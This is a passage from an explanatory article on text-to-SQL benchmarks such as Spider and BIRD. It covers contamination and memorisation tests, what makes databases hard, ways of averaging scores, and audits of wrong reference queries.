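| Fewer words in common with the original | Grouped rewordings by the share of words they had in common with the original | Accuracy still fell with rank in both groups |
| Lost links to the schema | Read several questions that a model had answered only in the original wording | The words that pointed to tables and columns were still there |
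| GPT-5's style of writing | Had Llama 4 Maverick write new rewordings for Spider | Accuracy still fell with rank |
| Randomness in the models' answers | Repeated the test on two models with the random element switched off | The trend was the same |

The length control is convincing, but the control for shared words weights every word equally, so it can miss a question that keeps most of its words but loses the one that names the right column. The check on schema links should have caught such cases, but it covered only a few questions, and the test's own designers read them.

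When Llama reworded the questions, the three models tested lost between 6 and 8 points by rank 10. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, fell from 77.05% to 69.11%. Safarzadeh and colleagues call this comparable to the result with GPT-5's rewordings, but there every model had lost more than 10 points by the last ranks. The downward trend seems reliable, but its size depends partly on which model rewords the questions.

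Some of the losses also occur because a rewording changes the meaning of the question. One Spider question is about the home countries of singers over 20, but the rewording at rank 8 changes this to how many countries there are. The model returned a count, which was right for the new question but did not match the reference query.

To find out how common such changes are, Safarzadeh and colleagues had people compare 300 rewordings with the original Spider questions, 100 each from ranks 1, 5 and 10. The annotators judged that almost 15% had a different meaning, which is a large share compared with accuracy losses of 10 to 15 points. If 14% of rewordings changed the meaning, and a model with 77% accuracy got all of those wrong, its score would fall by about 11 points for that reason alone. The true loss from changed meanings would be smaller, because a slightly altered question often has the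 same answer.

Faulty rewordings can explain the steady decline only if they are more common at higher ranks. The annotators found no such trend. But with 100 rewordings per rank, the margin of error on a difference between two ranks is about ten points, so the check could have missed a difference large enough to matter.

### Why BIRD's scores may hold steady

The link between a benchmark's age and its sensitivity to wording is a correlation, as Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, and it rests on fewer independent cases than the table suggests. Spider, SParC and CoSQL came out within 13 months of each other and use the same databases. In effect, the comparison is between BIRD and the Spider family, which differ in many ways besides age. The differences within the Spider family could come from the conversations, since the earlier turns stay the same and the model can still infer from them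 what the user wants.

BIRD's hints may also make models less sensitive to rewording, because they still point to the right column or value when the wording of the question changes. *text2ql* (2026) gives this explanation for its surprising finding that GPT-4o mini matched the reference query more often on BIRD (70%) than on Spider (62%). With only 50 questions from each benchmark, that gap is less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence about whether hints have this effect. Repeating the SPENCE test on BIRD without hints would be more informative.

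The way GPT-5 reworded the questions could also have made BIRD easier. The published prompt contains the schema and the reference query but not the original question, so the new questions can include details from the query. One BIRD question asks about schools under the "Elementary School District", which the database stores as code 52. Most of its published rewordings ask about schools with "a DOC value of 52" or something similar, which gives the model both the column and the value.

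In another example, the original question asks about "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County, but all ten rewordings ask about schools in general. Either GPT-5 dropped the school-type condition, or the reference query never had it. If the query never had it, the rewordings would match the stored answer better than the original question does, which could help explain why some models did slightly better on reworded BIRD questions. The human check covered only Spider, so nobody knows how often such mismatches occur in BIRD.

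BIRD's result is weak evidence that the six models had not seen the benchmark. All six came out at least a year after it, so its public questions could have been in their training data too.

### Sensitivity to wording without memorised answers

Earlier reworded versions of Spider show that a model can depend heavily on wording without having seen the test questions. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, created Spider-Syn by substituting synonyms for words that refer to tables, columns or stored values. Four graduate students chose the replacements, and native English speakers helped review them. The students used common words that fit the subject, such as "nation" for "country" and "number of residents" for "population", and changed about one word or phrase per question. They kept "name", "age", "id" and "year" because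 people rarely call these anything else.

Gan and colleagues then tested four systems that had learned text-to-SQL only from Spider's training set. The scores are for exact matches with the reference query on the development set:

| System | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 24.9 |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 24.8 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 29.1 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 21.5 |

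These systems could not have memorised the development questions, because three had no pretrained language model and the fourth used BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They still lost more accuracy when one word per question was changed than the models in the SPENCE test lost when questions were completely reworded.

The drop in accuracy came from schema linking. Most of the errors were in the parts of the query that name columns, while accuracy on keywords such as `WHERE` and `ORDER BY` barely fell. When Gan and colleagues added the new synonyms to the schema, RAT-SQL with BERT recovered from 48.2% to 62.6% without further training. That is a best case, because the test used the same synonyms. With synonyms collected automatically, the score was 56.0%.

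Modern language models know far more synonyms, so their scores should drop much less. But the experiment shows why a drop after rewording can't by itself establish contamination. Spider's questions often repeat the database's own words, and any model that has learned to rely on this will do worse when the words change.

Spider-Realistic, another variant, changes the questions, which *Every Step Counts* (2026) describes as more conversational and less complete. One part of Dr.Spider keeps the questions but abbreviates the names in the schema, producing 2,853 test cases from Spider's 1,034 development questions. A memorised query would fail on these because its column names no longer exist. But abbreviations are also harder to understand, so a lower score could reflect either memorisation or the harder names.

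*EGREFINE* (2026) used the abbreviated schemas to find out whether a language model can restore readable names. It tested three prompting methods with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model:

| Prompting method | Original Spider names | Names restored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | 72.77% | 72.34% |
| DIN-SQL | 80.41% | 75.85% |
| MAC-SQL style | 63.79% | 57.17% |

With the restored names, C3 almost reached its original score, but the other two methods remained 4.6 and 6.6 points below theirs. C3 therefore probably did not depend on memorised column names. The other methods may have scored lower because the restored names were unfamiliar, or just because those names were worse than the originals.

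### Testing recall directly in Claude Opus 5.5

Memon and colleagues used a more direct test on Claude Opus 5.5, a model from late 2026. They gave the model a question and the name of the database it refers to, but no schema, and asked for a query. Without the schema, a model can only guess the tables and columns or remember them. The team counted how many queries returned the right result and how many matched the text of the reference query, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. No comparable tests of GPT-6 or Gemini 4 appear to have been published.

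A second probe gave Opus the first half of a benchmark question and asked it to complete the rest. Opus saw the name of the dataset in one version and not in the other. The comparison helps to separate memory from guessing, since the half-question is equally easy to guess in both versions. The results were:

| | Spider-Realistic | KaggleDBQA | BIRD training databases | BIRD Mini-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
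| Questions | 508 | 185 | 348 | 500 |
| Right result without the schema | 94.7% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Same text as the reference query | 92.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| Right result with access to the database | 92.7% | 76.2% | 80.2% | not given |
| Half-questions completed word for word, dataset named | 22 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Half-questions completed word for word, dataset not named | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

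These results are much stronger evidence of exposure than the column names that GPT-3.5 filled in. Opus reproduced whole queries, down to a particular dataset's abbreviations for table names. On two of the sets, it did slightly better without the database than with it. This makes sense if it had memorized many of the stored answers, since a model that uses the data may interpret the question differently.

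The probe has no unseen dataset for comparison, so it does not show how many short queries, such as `SELECT count(*) FROM singer`, Opus could have guessed. Guessing can hardly explain the completed questions, though. Naming the dataset raised the number of exact completions on BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the development set, from 25 to 91.

BIRD may have been less familiar than Spider to the models of 2024 and 2025, as the SPENCE test suggested, but Opus can reproduce more than half of BIRD's Mini-Dev queries from memory. Rewording questions may also be a poor test for current models. Spider-Realistic rewords Spider's questions, and Opus still returned the exact reference query for 92.3% of them. But Spider-Realistic has been public since 2021, so Opus may have learned the new wordings too.

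A positive result on a test of word-for-word memory is more informative than a negative one, because a model may have trained on a benchmark even if it cannot reproduce it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* found that these tests miss contamination in smaller and open models.

Opus can recite the answers, but it may not need them to score well. To test this, Memon and colleagues had another model rename every table and column in eight BIRD training databases and reword the questions. Opus, which had a tool for exploring the database, got 129 of 177 questions right with the new names and 128 with the old ones. A memorised query could not have run on the renamed databases, so Opus's score here does not seem to depend on exact recall.

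Opus could still have remembered the structure of a query and filled in the new names. It also started from LuthorSQL's candidate queries, which the team had translated to the new names, and this help would have made any drop smaller. The result applies only to a model that can explore the database. A model that receives just the schema and the question has less information, so memory could matter more.

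Opus also did well on databases that it could not have seen. Memon and colleagues built eight databases from public data dated July 2026 or later, after the model's training data ended, and Opus answered 97.4% of 227 questions correctly. This shows that it can write good queries without having seen the benchmark, but not how much of its BIRD score comes from memory, because the new questions are easier and often name the columns they need.

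BIRD's corrected answers allow another test, because a model that had memorised the old queries would tend to repeat their mistakes. The 2025 revision changed the correct result for 83 of the development questions on which Memon and colleagues compared the two models. Opus, with LuthorSQL's candidates, matched the old result on 39 of these questions and the new one on 26. LuthorSQL on its own matched the old result on 15 and the new one on 24. This pattern is consistent with Opus remembering the old answers, but with so few questions, neither difference is statistically significant.

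## Why some databases are harder than others

Some databases are harder to query than others, so a model can score very differently on two databases even if it has seen neither before. Benchmarks label each question's difficulty, and these labels predict accuracy fairly well, but they explain only part of the difference between databases.

### How questions get their difficulty labels

Spider's four difficulty levels, from easy to extra hard, depend only on how many parts the reference query has, such as conditions, joins, groupings and nested queries.

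Li and colleagues considered this too narrow for BIRD, because the wording of a question, the knowledge it requires and the state of the data also affect how well people and models do. They had BIRD's SQL writers rate every question from 1 to 3 on four scales:

| Scale | Rating of 1 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Clear at once | Very ambiguous |
| Outside knowledge | None needed | A great deal needed |
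| Data | Simple tables and values | Hard to follow even with the description files |
| SQL | Few keywords | Many functions and a complex structure |

The four ratings count equally. Experts then ranked the questions by their ratings and divided them into simple, moderate and challenging.

Li and colleagues report that 30% of questions are simple, 60% moderate and 10% challenging, but the first two figures seem to be swapped. *Companion Agents* (2026) gives about 60% simple and 30% moderate, which fits the published scores much better. Memon and colleagues' results for each level imply that the development set has 925 simple, 464 moderate and 145 challenging questions. *ReToolSQL* gives 860, 443 and 231, so more than one set of labels seems to be in use.

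For the hidden test set, *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) lists 949 simple, 555 moderate and 285 challenging questions. The table shows accuracy by level for three systems, all with BIRD's hints:

| System and part of BIRD | Simple | Moderate | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023), development | 45.44% | 26.14% | 19.01% | 37.22% |
| ChatGPT (2023), test | 49.21% | 31.89% | 20.70% | 39.30% |
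| Agentar-Scale-SQL (2025), test | 86.83% | 78.20% | 71.23% | 81.67% |
| LuthorSQL (2026), development | 69.41% | 45.69% | 39.31% | 59.39% |

In every row, accuracy falls as the labeled difficulty rises. On the test set, the gap between simple and challenging questions was 28.5 points for ChatGPT and is 15.6 for Agentar-Scale-SQL. But questions with the same label can differ in difficulty. ChatGPT scored higher on the test set than on the development set at all three levels. It also scored higher overall, even though 16% of the test questions are challenging, compared with about 9% of the development questions. Something about the databases affects difficulty in ways the labels don't capture.

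### A short hard query and a long easy one

One question about BIRD's toxicology database asks how many chemical compounds are carcinogenic. The correct query fits on one line:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM molecule WHERE label = '+';
```

This query is easy by Spider's rule because it uses one table and one condition. But the column name `label` does not suggest cancer, and the schema does not show which sign marks a carcinogen. In *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026) gave a model the question without BIRD's hint, and it wrongly counted the molecules marked "-". The model answered correctly after they renamed the column `carcinogenic_flag`.

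A long query can be easy if the wording of the question spells out each part. Suppose the owner of the invented shop, with its tables of customers and orders, makes this request: "Looking only at orders with an amount above 50, list each city that has at least two such orders, with the number of orders and their total amount, highest total first." The query is:

```sql
SELECT c.city, COUNT(*), SUM(o.amount)
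FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.amount > 50
GROUP BY c.city
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 2
ORDER BY SUM(o.amount) DESC;
```

Under Spider's rule, this query would count as much harder than the one about carcinogens, because it has a join, a grouping, two calculations and a sort. But each phrase in the request corresponds to one column or one SQL keyword, so a current model should rarely get it wrong.

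### What makes a database hard

The typical mistakes have changed since 2023. Of the 500 ChatGPT errors that Li and colleagues examined, 41.6% came from linking the question to the wrong tables or columns and 40.8% from misunderstanding what the database contained, including inventing tables. GPT-5.1 rarely invents tables on BIRD, according to Venkat and Anjali. Most wrong queries now run without an error. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) let the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B repair queries that failed to run. For 640 of the 672 questions it still got wrong, the query ran but returned the wrong result. Most of the remaining difficulty is in working out what the names and values in a database mean.

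The number of tables matters less in BIRD than one might expect. Five of the 11 development databases have at most six tables, and Beskorovainyi's prompts, including the schema, averaged only about 370 tokens. Keeping only the tables that shared a word with the question or its hint did not significantly help any model. For 12.8% of questions, this filter removed a table that the query needed, and it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 4.2 points.

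*Guided Table Retrieval for Structured Data Search* (2026) measured how often a system finds the right tables in each database. The system found almost all of them for California schools and the Czech bank, but fewer for European football, where questions often refer to tables indirectly. California schools and the bank are still among the hardest databases for writing SQL, so the difficulty there must come mainly from choosing columns and values within the right tables. California schools, for example, has 89 columns in three tables.

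Very large databases are also harder because many of their columns look almost the same. *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases* (2026) finds that these databases grow mostly through repeated groups of columns and sets of near-identical tables. A model may not be able to pick the right column from its name and data type alone.

Opaque names are a problem in small databases too. In the Czech bank database, the table of districts has an identifier column and 15 others named `A2` to `A16`. Without documentation, nobody could guess that `A2` holds the district's name. Most names in BIRD are clearer. *SQLMorph* (2026) classes roughly 80% of the names in the development databases as natural, while the share calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures is about 65% of the columns. Documentation can make up for poor names. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific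 Metadata* (2026) cites an earlier study in which column descriptions raised accuracy by over 20% on columns with uninformative names.

Specialist codes are harder to deal with because a readable column name does not explain the values in the column. In the California schools data, for instance, the code 31 marks a state special school. A model can inspect the column and find 31 without learning what it means.

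Untidy data can make a reasonable query return the wrong answer. One of the tables on California schools has rows that are not schools, so a query has to exclude them by requiring a school name. In the toxicology database, some connections between atoms have no link to a bond. The answer to a question about the connections of atom 19 is 498. A query that also joins the tables of bonds and molecules would return the same answer if the data were complete, but it returns 377 because the join drops every row with a missing link.

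Finally, a word in a question may fit several columns. BIRD's Formula 1 database has two columns called `points`, one for the points a driver won in a single race and one for the driver's running total in the championship, so a question about the driver with the most points could refer to either. Similarly, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city of Fresno or in Fresno County when a database has a column for each. *ARCS* (2026) points out that such ambiguity depends on both the question and the schema. "New York" could ordinarily mean the city or the state, but it is unambiguous in a database that has a column for cities and none for states.

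Ambiguity now accounts for most of the errors that the strongest systems make on corrected questions. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained a model that matched BIRD's human score on two corrected versions of 498 development questions. They then examined its 64 remaining failures, which involve 43 different questions:

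| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The question leaves the form of the answer open, such as a lap time as text or in milliseconds | 20 |
| The question leaves open which rows to include or how to group them | 15 |
| A word fits more than one column or value | 9 |
| The model missed a condition that the data require, or misread a column | 12 |
| Other errors by the model | 8 |

In the first 44 cases, the model's own developers judged its query to be a reasonable reading of the question, so an outsider might classify some cases differently. Still, few of the failures occurred because the model couldn't write long queries.

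### Accuracy by database

Zhang and colleagues ranked BIRD's 11 development databases by the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They merged the databases into one schema with 75 tables and left out BIRD's hints and column descriptions. Half of the development questions supplied examples for the prompts, and the other half, 767 questions, served as the test. They do not say which end of the ranking is lowest, but the order makes sense only if the hardest database comes first:

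| Rank | Database | Tables | Columns | Columns with clear names | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient records on thrombosis | 3 | 64 | 18.8% | 82 |
| 2 | California schools | 3 | 89 | 50.6% | 47 |
| 3 | Czech bank | 8 | 55 | 60.0% | 46 |
| 4 | European football | 7 | 199 | 51.3% | 58 |
| 5 | Formula 1 | 13 | 94 | 88.3% | 86 |
| 6 | Toxicology | 4 | 11 | 72.7% | 81 |
| 7 | Card games | 6 | 115 | 73.9% | 93 |
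| 8 | Card payments at petrol stations | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 34 |
| 9 | Student club | 8 | 48 | 100% | 76 |
| 10 | Superheroes | 10 | 31 | 67.7% | 59 |
| 11 | Statistics forum | 8 | 71 | 88.7% | 105 |

A rank correlation shows how closely this order follows each feature. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Calculated from the table, with positive values meaning that databases with more of a feature were easier, the correlations are:

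| Feature | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of columns with clear names | 0.78 |
| Number of tables | 0.52 |
| Number of columns | −0.32 |

With only 11 databases, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.62 in either direction to stand out from chance. Only the correlation for clear names meets that threshold. Databases with more tables were, if anything, easier. The ranking is rough because the standard error of a score near 50% is about seven points on a database with 47 questions, so databases with similar scores could easily swap places. Names also matter more in this test than in BIRD's official one, which supplies hints.

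Opaque names may be more a sign of a hard database than the cause of the difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model rename the tables and columns, accuracy on the merged BIRD databases rose by only 0.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the system. New names can also mislead, because a plausible name may lead the model to the wrong table. A fuller redesign that also offered ready-made joins and hid seemingly irrelevant tables raised Gemini's overall accuracy from 48.1% to 52.3%. Accuracy rose on eight databases and fell on two, including a drop of 5.4 points on card games. The redesign did not change accuracy on the patient records, despite their opaque names. Zhang and colleagues suspect that medical terms and the meaning of stored values caused the remaining errors there.

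Other techniques also work better on some databases than on others. When Beskorovainyi let Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repair failed queries, the model's score rose by 3.9 points. Resampling the databases gave a 95% interval from 1.3 to 8.2 points, and much of that width came from differences in the gain between databases.

An older breakdown gives a similar picture. Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, compared the accuracy of DIN-SQL, then a leading prompting method, on five of these databases:

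| Database | Difficulty labels | DIN-SQL's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes | Mostly simple | High |
| California schools | Mostly simple | Low |
| Patient records on thrombosis | Moderate | Low |
| Toxicology | Harder than the bank's | Similar to the bank's |

The superhero and California schools databases have a similar mix of difficulty labels but very different accuracy, so the mix of labels cannot explain the gap. Wrong reference queries could explain part of it, since Wretblad and colleagues found them more often in the schools data.

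### Averaging per question or per database

A benchmark score also depends on how many questions each database has. Take an invented benchmark with three databases and two models:

| | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 200 | 80% | 70% |
| Retail | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| Healthcare | 40 | 40% | 65% |
| Average per question | | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Average per database | | 60% | 70% |

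The average per question divides all correct answers by all questions. The average per database gives each of the three percentages the same weight:

```
Per question, A:  (160 + 36 + 16) / 300 = 212 / 300 = 70.7%
Per question, B:  (140 + 45 + 26) / 300 = 211 / 300 = 70.3%
Per database, A:  (80 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 60%
Per database, B:  (70 + 75 + 65) / 3 = 70%
```

The models differ by one correct answer on the first average and by ten points on the second. Model A is better only at sports, but two-thirds of the questions are about sports.

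The per-question average is the right one if the benchmark's mix of questions matches the mix users will ask, as it might for a sports broadcaster that also runs a small shop. It is also the right one for someone who only wants to know how many of the benchmark's questions a model can answer.

The average per database is better for a buyer who will install the system on one new database and does not know which of the tested ones it will resemble. For that buyer, each tested database is one example of what could happen, regardless of how many questions it has. But databases with few questions make this average less stable. One more correct answer in healthcare raises it by 0.83 points, compared with 0.17 points in sports. Questions on the same database also tend to succeed or fail together, so three databases are a small sample for either average.

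A buyer who knows the intended use can do better than both by weighting the scores accordingly. If a company expects 10% of its questions to be about sports, 60% about retail and 30% about healthcare, the expected accuracies are:

```
A:  0.1 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 56%
B:  0.1 × 70 + 0.6 × 75 + 0.3 × 65 = 71.5%
```

A hospital should ignore the other two databases and look at the healthcare scores alone.

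BIRD's official score is an average over all questions, so databases with more questions count more. In the half of the development set that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, the statistics forum, which is the easiest database in their ranking, has 105 questions. That gives it about three times the weight of the database of card payments at petrol stations, which has 34. Publishing the score and number of questions for each database would let readers calculate whichever average they need.

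### Why a gap between domains is hard to interpret

Model A's 40% on healthcare looks like a weakness in medicine. But the healthcare database might also have wider tables, more opaque names or harder questions than the sports database. The mix of questions can create a large gap by itself. Suppose a model answers 80% of simple questions and 50% of challenging ones correctly in both fields. If 90% of the sports questions are simple, but only 30% of the healthcare questions are, the scores will be:

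```
Sports:      0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%
Healthcare:  0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59%
```

The 18-point gap disappears when questions with the same difficulty rating are compared. Spider's labels suit this comparison better than BIRD's, because BIRD's ratings include the difficulty of the data and the knowledge required. Matching questions by BIRD's ratings would therefore remove some of the difference a researcher wants to measure.

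Another way to control the mix is to write a balanced set of questions. In *SQLBench*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) adapted BIRD questions into four groups of 50, which need one, two, three, and four or more tables. Only 20 questions in BIRD's development set need at least four tables, so they extended some three-table questions. The groups still differ in their number of columns, which averages 23 for the one-table questions and 57 for the two-table questions. A difference in accuracy between those two groups could therefore come from the extra columns as well as from the join.

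Researchers can test the effect of names by changing them and leaving the data alone. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes copies of 30 databases in which every table and column has a meaningless name, such as `t_8e107`. In the first version, 213 of 2,312 descriptions still contained the old names, so such copies need checking. If the gap between sports and healthcare shrinks on these copies, the original names probably contribute to it. As in the contamination tests, renaming cannot show whether the original names helped because they were clear or because they were familiar.

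Schema size needs a separate control. For databases in both fields, a researcher could give the model only the tables and columns that each reference query uses and check whether the gap remains.

Model B scores only five points lower on healthcare than on sports, while model A scores 40 points lower. The healthcare questions are therefore not impossible, but something about them is particularly hard for A. It could be the medical content, or A might handle wide tables badly.

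A benchmark needs several databases per field to separate the effect of the field from the effects of size and naming. These should include small medical databases with clear names and large sports databases with cryptic ones. Only one of the 11 databases in BIRD's development set contains patient records, and it also has the most opaque names, so a low score on it could reflect the medicine or the names.

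## Wrong reference answers and where they cluster

A low score on a database can also come from mistakes in its reference queries. One question about BIRD's card game database asks what percentage of cards without power are in French. The database stores each card once in one table and each translation of a card in another. BIRD's reference query joins the two, so a card with six translations takes up six rows, and then counts rows instead of cards. The figures that Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) give in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* show how much this matters:

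```
Reference query:  14,892 French rows / about 114,800 card-and-language rows = 13.0%
Correct answer:   14,892 cards with a French version / 31,053 cards         = 48.0%
```

Execution accuracy marks a model wrong for answering 48% and right for repeating the annotator's slip.

### Faults in five BIRD databases

Wretblad and colleagues checked all 106 development questions on the Czech bank database, a choice they made partly because they were working with the Swedish bank SEB. They also checked 20 random questions on each of four other databases. Two members of the team, both experts in SQL, judged the questions independently. The table adds a 95% confidence interval to each share, calculated with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples:

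| Database | Questions with any fault | 95% interval | Wrong reference query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech bank | 52 of 106 (49%) | 40–58% | 22 of 106 (21%) |
| California schools | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26–66% | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Patient records on thrombosis | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22–61% | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Toxicology | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18–57% | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Superheroes | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5–36% | 1 of 20 (5%) |

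Samples of 20 are too small to rank the databases. If the schools and superhero questions were equally likely to be faulty, a gap as large as nine against three would still occur about one time in 12. The difference between the bank and superhero databases is firmer, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. The order of the schools, thrombosis and toxicology databases could easily be due to chance.

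The first column also mixes serious faults with trivial ones. The faults in the bank questions include 23 spelling or grammar errors and 17 vague questions. A misspelt word seldom changes the right answer, but a wrong reference query always puts the score in doubt. The California schools database does worst on wrong reference queries, and a gap as large as the one between it and the superhero database would arise by chance about one time in 50. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because this pair is the most extreme of ten possible pairs.

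Wrong reference queries limit the score a correct system can get. If the samples are typical and each wrong query returns a wrong result, a system that answered everything correctly would score about 60% on California schools and 95% on superheroes. *SpotIt* (2025), which uses formal methods to search for databases on which two queries return different results, also concludes that even a perfect system could not reach 100% on BIRD as a whole.

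Models do worst on the databases with the most wrong queries. Zhang, Miao and Wang rank these five by Gemini's accuracy, from lowest to highest, as thrombosis, schools, bank, toxicology and superheroes. Ranking them by wrong queries, from most to fewest, only swaps the first two. Some of the apparent difficulty may therefore come from errors in the reference answers. Confusing schemas could also explain the link, since they mislead annotators as well as models. Five databases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly as Wretblad and colleagues chose some of them for their unusually high or low accuracy.

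### Four kinds of fault

Jin and colleagues examined a larger part of BIRD (the 498 distinct questions in its Mini-Dev set) and 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with much larger databases. An AI reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries against each database and reported suspected mistakes. Two of the four team members then checked every report, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

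| Kind of fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the schema or the data | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the hint gets the subject matter wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question allows several readings or leaves the output unclear | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with at least one fault | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

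Two BIRD questions, for example, ask for values strictly between two limits, but their reference queries use `BETWEEN`, which includes the limits. A Spider 2.0 reference query about the weather near a given point swaps latitude and longitude. Seven other Spider 2.0 reference queries strip quotation marks from the output, although the questions don't ask for this, so a system that leaves the marks in fails all seven.

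The share of questions found to be faulty depends on who checks them and how thoroughly. The company Arcwise had already reported 161 faulty questions in Mini-Dev. The AI reviewer flagged 274, of which people confirmed 228, and it missed 23 that Arcwise had found. Together these make 251. The other 12 in the team's total of 263 presumably came from the last step, in which the team looked for known mistakes elsewhere in the same databases. The team did not systematically read the questions that the reviewer had passed, so the true number may be higher.

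It also depends on what counts as a fault. Jin and colleagues released two corrected versions of the 498 questions, which Zhu, Choi and colleagues compare:

| Corrected | Arcwise-Plat-Full | Arcwise-Plat-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference queries | 132 (26.5%) | 80 (16.1%) |
| Questions | 88 (17.7%) | 0 |
| External knowledge | 97 (19.4%) | 0 |

In the second version, each query only has to answer the question and hint as written, however clumsy they are, and only 80 queries failed. A system that understood BIRD's questions perfectly would therefore lose about 16 points on Mini-Dev to wrong queries, plus any lost to ambiguous questions, rather than the 53 that the headline figure might suggest.

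The 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions are those with public reference queries, out of 547 in total. If they were a random sample, the estimated share of faulty questions in the full set would be between 54% and 71%, but the organisers did not necessarily pick them at random. The benchmark's team had reworded 71 of the 121 in July 2025 to make them clearer. According to Jin and colleagues, this lowered the number of faulty questions only from 80 to 76 and introduced new mistakes into six. One reworded question defines the percentage of motorcyclists killed as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100%. The team also revised its reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the current share of faulty questions may be lower.

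### One misunderstanding, many questions

Many of BIRD's faults are the same mistake made several times in one database. These are the repeated ones that Jin and colleagues list for Mini-Dev:

| Database | Misunderstanding | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records on thrombosis | Age is the difference between two years | 9 |
| Statistics forum | Whoever edited a post also wrote it | 6 |
| California schools | Every row is a school | 5 |
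| Formula 1 | A driver who finished laps behind did not finish | 5 |
| California schools | "K-12" means grades 1 to 12 | 3 |
| Student club | Each event has a single budget row | 3 |

The mistake about rows in the California schools data began in BIRD's documentation. The `rtype` column holds an `S` for schools and another value for school districts, but the description file calls the column "unuseful". People writing queries from that file had no reason to check the column, so the reference queries for five questions about schools also include districts. BIRD's double annotation did little to catch the mistake, because both query writers worked from the same file.

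In the Formula 1 database, a driver who is one lap behind when the winner crosses the line has the status "+1 Lap". BIRD's annotators left such drivers out when questions asked who had finished. Jin and colleagues at first counted all of them as finishers, but the published version of their paper applies the sport's 90% rule, under which a finisher must complete at least 90% of the winner's distance. In a 60-lap race that means 54 laps, so a finisher can be at most six laps behind. Including every "+n Lap" driver, as the first correction did, is therefore still an error, though a smaller one than leaving them all out.

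The hint for calculating patients' ages is to subtract the year of birth from the current year. By this formula, someone born in November 1950 is already 40 in March 1990, eight months too early. The formula is wrong for everyone whose birthday is still to come that year, about half of all patients on an average date. A model that calculates ages correctly therefore loses points on any question where a patient near an age limit changes the result. The formula could be defended as a convention, since the hint states it openly and a model that follows the hint will match the reference query.

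This kind of repetition makes the questions on one database even less independent. A system that ignores `rtype` can be marked correct on up to five questions because of one oversight, while a system that inspects the column and uses it can be marked wrong on the same five.

### Google's audit and the older benchmarks

Faulty labels are common outside BIRD too. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google looked for them in Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA with two methods that judge a query without a reference answer. In one, a language model that hasn't seen the original question translates the query back into a question, and the two questions are compared. In the other, a model invents a tiny database, answers the question by reading the data, and checks whether the query returns the same answer.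 A third check asks a model to criticize the query. Requiring a query to pass all three caught 64% of the wrong queries from a leading system but also rejected about a third of the correct ones, so people still have to review what the checks flag.

That leading system failed on 16.5% of Spider's questions, 41.3% of BIRD's and 43.0% of KaggleDBQA's when scored against the official reference queries. Alrashed and colleagues traced more than two-thirds of the failures to flawed labels. If that share held for BIRD alone, the system's real failure rate there would be below 14%.

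This does not mean that two-thirds of the labels are flawed, because a good system answers most sound questions correctly. Its failures are therefore largely on questions with a wrong reference answer, and the share of such questions among the failures grows as the system improves. In *GBV-SQL* (2025), three graduate students reviewed one system's results on Spider's development set and found faults in 183 questions that it had failed and 62 that it had passed, together 24% of the 1,034 questions. The system scored 96.5% on the rest, failing roughly 28, so almost nine in ten of its original failures were on faulty questions. The students belonged to the system's own team and had some interest in blaming the benchmark, but the share is in line with Google's finding.

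Spider's wrong reference answers also cluster. In its `flight_2` database, stray spaces in the text columns cause many reference queries to miss the rows they should find. A system that removes the spaces gets the right answer but is marked wrong.

*Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) reported signs of this problem. Human evaluators preferred the queries of a system built on GPT-4 to Spider's reference queries. *SpotIt* suggests an easy way to find the worst cases: if most systems disagree with a reference query, the query is probably wrong.

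### What corrections do to a ranking

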